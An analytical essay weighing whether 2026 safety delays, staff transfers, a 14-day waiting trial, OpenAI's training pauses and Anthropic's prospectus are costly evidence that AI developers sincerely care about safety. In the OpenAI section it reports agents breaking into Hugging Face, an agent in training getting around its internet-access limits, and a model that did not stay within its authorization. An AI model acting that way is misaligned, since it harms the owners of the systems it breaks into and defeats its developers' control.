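Losing time may hurt a developer much more than giving money away. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The company wanted the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and said it would wait longer if the work was not good enough by January. Smaller research projects continued.

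Releasing the new model six weeks late might cost Anthropic roughly $1.6 billion in revenue. This estimate assumes the model would have raised sales by 20%, and that Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week, based on its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. The 20% is a guess, but new models clearly matter to sales, since more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If rivals used the six weeks to take the lead, the loss could be several times larger.

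Anthropic's shares began trading the same month, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. A rise of roughly 0.1% in that valuation would offset the lost revenue. Greater public trust could cause such a rise, but investors' disappointment at slower growth could just as easily cause a fall. Nobody can measure this effect precisely, so it is uncertain whether the delay passes the costly-signal test.

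The delay is still moderate evidence that Anthropic's concern for safety is sincere. A developer that cared only about growth would have been reluctant to announce a delay just after going public. But better security also protects the model weights, which are among Anthropic's most valuable assets, and outsiders cannot confirm that pretraining would otherwise have started in November. The evaluators now working inside the company could help confirm this if Anthropic let them publish what they know about the original schedule.

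Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. If the total reaches 150, that would be about 3% of its roughly 5,300 employees, and probably a much larger share of the people who can improve a frontier model. This is somewhat better evidence than a promised date, because employees would know if the transfers were fake, and some employees have already criticized the company in public.

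The other new measure is a trial in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make the next one more capable. During the wait, it may still use the model for safety and security work once it has judged the model safe for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even a wait that long would let AI progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams.

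Two weeks is a small sacrifice, and Anthropic can end the trial at any time, so this is only weak evidence of sincerity. The trial may also help legislators learn how burdensome a waiting period is before they require one.

Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Mynavi News links the fall to his remark that Anthropic was using Claude to replace outside software with its own, but other news also moved the market that day, so the link is uncertain. None of the three companies trains frontier models in competition with Anthropic, and the fall does not show what investors thought of the delay. A better test would compare Anthropic's own shares with those of similar companies over several days.

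### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI also delayed its own work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. On September 20 an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. Days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stick to what it was authorized to do.

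OpenAI probably lost some sales to Anthropic, its closest competitor, by shelving a flagship model. In late October thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model available and would keep that lead at least until OpenAI released its 6.2 models.

There were also strong commercial reasons for stopping. A model that exceeds its instructions may break into the systems of a customer or a stranger, and the victims can sue. OpenAI was already facing questions from Congress, and the Federal Trade Commission had sent it a legal demand for information about safety incidents. A maker of cars or medicines that cared only about profit might well hold back a product with a comparable fault. A company that wanted weak rules would have another reason to stop voluntarily, because that might persuade Congress that no new law was needed.

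The pauses are therefore weak evidence of a sincere concern for safety, despite their cost. They are better evidence that a leading developer can stop for a while without a law or an agreement with its rivals. OpenAI may also have found it easier to stop because it does not plan to sell shares to the public until 2027.

### The abandoned pledge and continued releases

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities and promised to pause if the safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect in February 2026, and would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In the new version, it promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, which inform the public but do not stop a model by themselves.

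A company that promises to pause gives up little until it has to keep the promise, which may attract customers and employees in the meantime. Anthropic dropped its promise as competition intensified, as a company that wanted only those benefits would. A sincere developer might also have dropped it, for the reason Jared Kaplan gave. A company that cared mainly about its image could have kept the promise and interpreted it loosely, but Anthropic changed the text openly and took the criticism.

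The change is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic was insincere about safety, but strong evidence that its voluntary promises may not last. Anthropic's six-week delay in November slightly improves its record. A month earlier, thezvi had concluded from the share prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only with the rest of the industry, but in November it slowed down alone.

Both companies also kept competing hard for users, with better models and lower prices. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% that month, after OpenAI had cut its prices fivefold in July.

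These releases are weak evidence that the developers are insincere, because a developer that earns most of its revenue from recent models would soon fall behind if it stopped releasing them. But they do count against any claim that either company always puts caution ahead of growth when the two conflict. The stock market may intensify that conflict. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion by late October, as its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. Investors also reward trust, since a serious accident could destroy much of the company's value, but quarterly reports always cover growth and mostly omit safety.

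### What Anthropic told investors about regulation

Anthropic's share prospectus deserves more weight than its essays because American securities law lets investors sue over important falsehoods and omissions in it. The prospectus presents regulation mainly as a drawback. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes it as saying that the rules Anthropic supports could increase its compliance burdens, limit its products or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". In another passage, quoted by Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warns that its own safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that do not adopt them.

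A company that was counting on regulation to hold back competitors might have described it to investors as an advantage, so the warnings count slightly against the market-protection reading. They are weak evidence because lawyers fill a prospectus with things that "could" happen, since a company that has warned of a problem is harder to sue when it occurs. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor, said that a sprawling list of risks is common. Leaving out a possible benefit is much safer than leaving out a risk, because investors rarely sue over an unexpected gain. A written boast about shutting out rivals could also have helped an antitrust case against the company.

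One warning also suggests a commercial reason to support disclosure laws. According to Lansing, Anthropic says in its prospectus that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors." Requiring the same disclosures from every frontier developer would reduce that disadvantage. Lansing, who is skeptical of the company, adds that talking openly about danger is good publicity because it makes Anthropic look trustworthy.

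Anthropic says it has backed political groups and expects to continue, even though its positions could bring retaliation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The government's measures against it in 2026 followed concerns about cyberattacks and a dispute over military uses of Claude, so they were not clearly retaliation for supporting regulation. Government contracts also bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue (Mint, *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*). Still, its willingness to keep provoking powerful politicians is moderate evidence that it does not want weak rules.

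The prospectus is harder to reconcile with Amodei's proposed speed limits. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is "closing the loop", or having its AI build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A binding waiting period would slow that plan, so paying to get one enacted would show that Anthropic was willing to give up much more than the 14-day trial does. It could still be self-interested if the law slowed every rival equally.

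Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a test of this kind on the day the November essay appeared. Someone would write the strong federal bill the essay describes, and Anthropic would then say publicly whether it supports the bill. Bullock said he would start to view Anthropic as "basically a good actor again" if it put significant resources behind such bills, but he predicted that it would oppose them.
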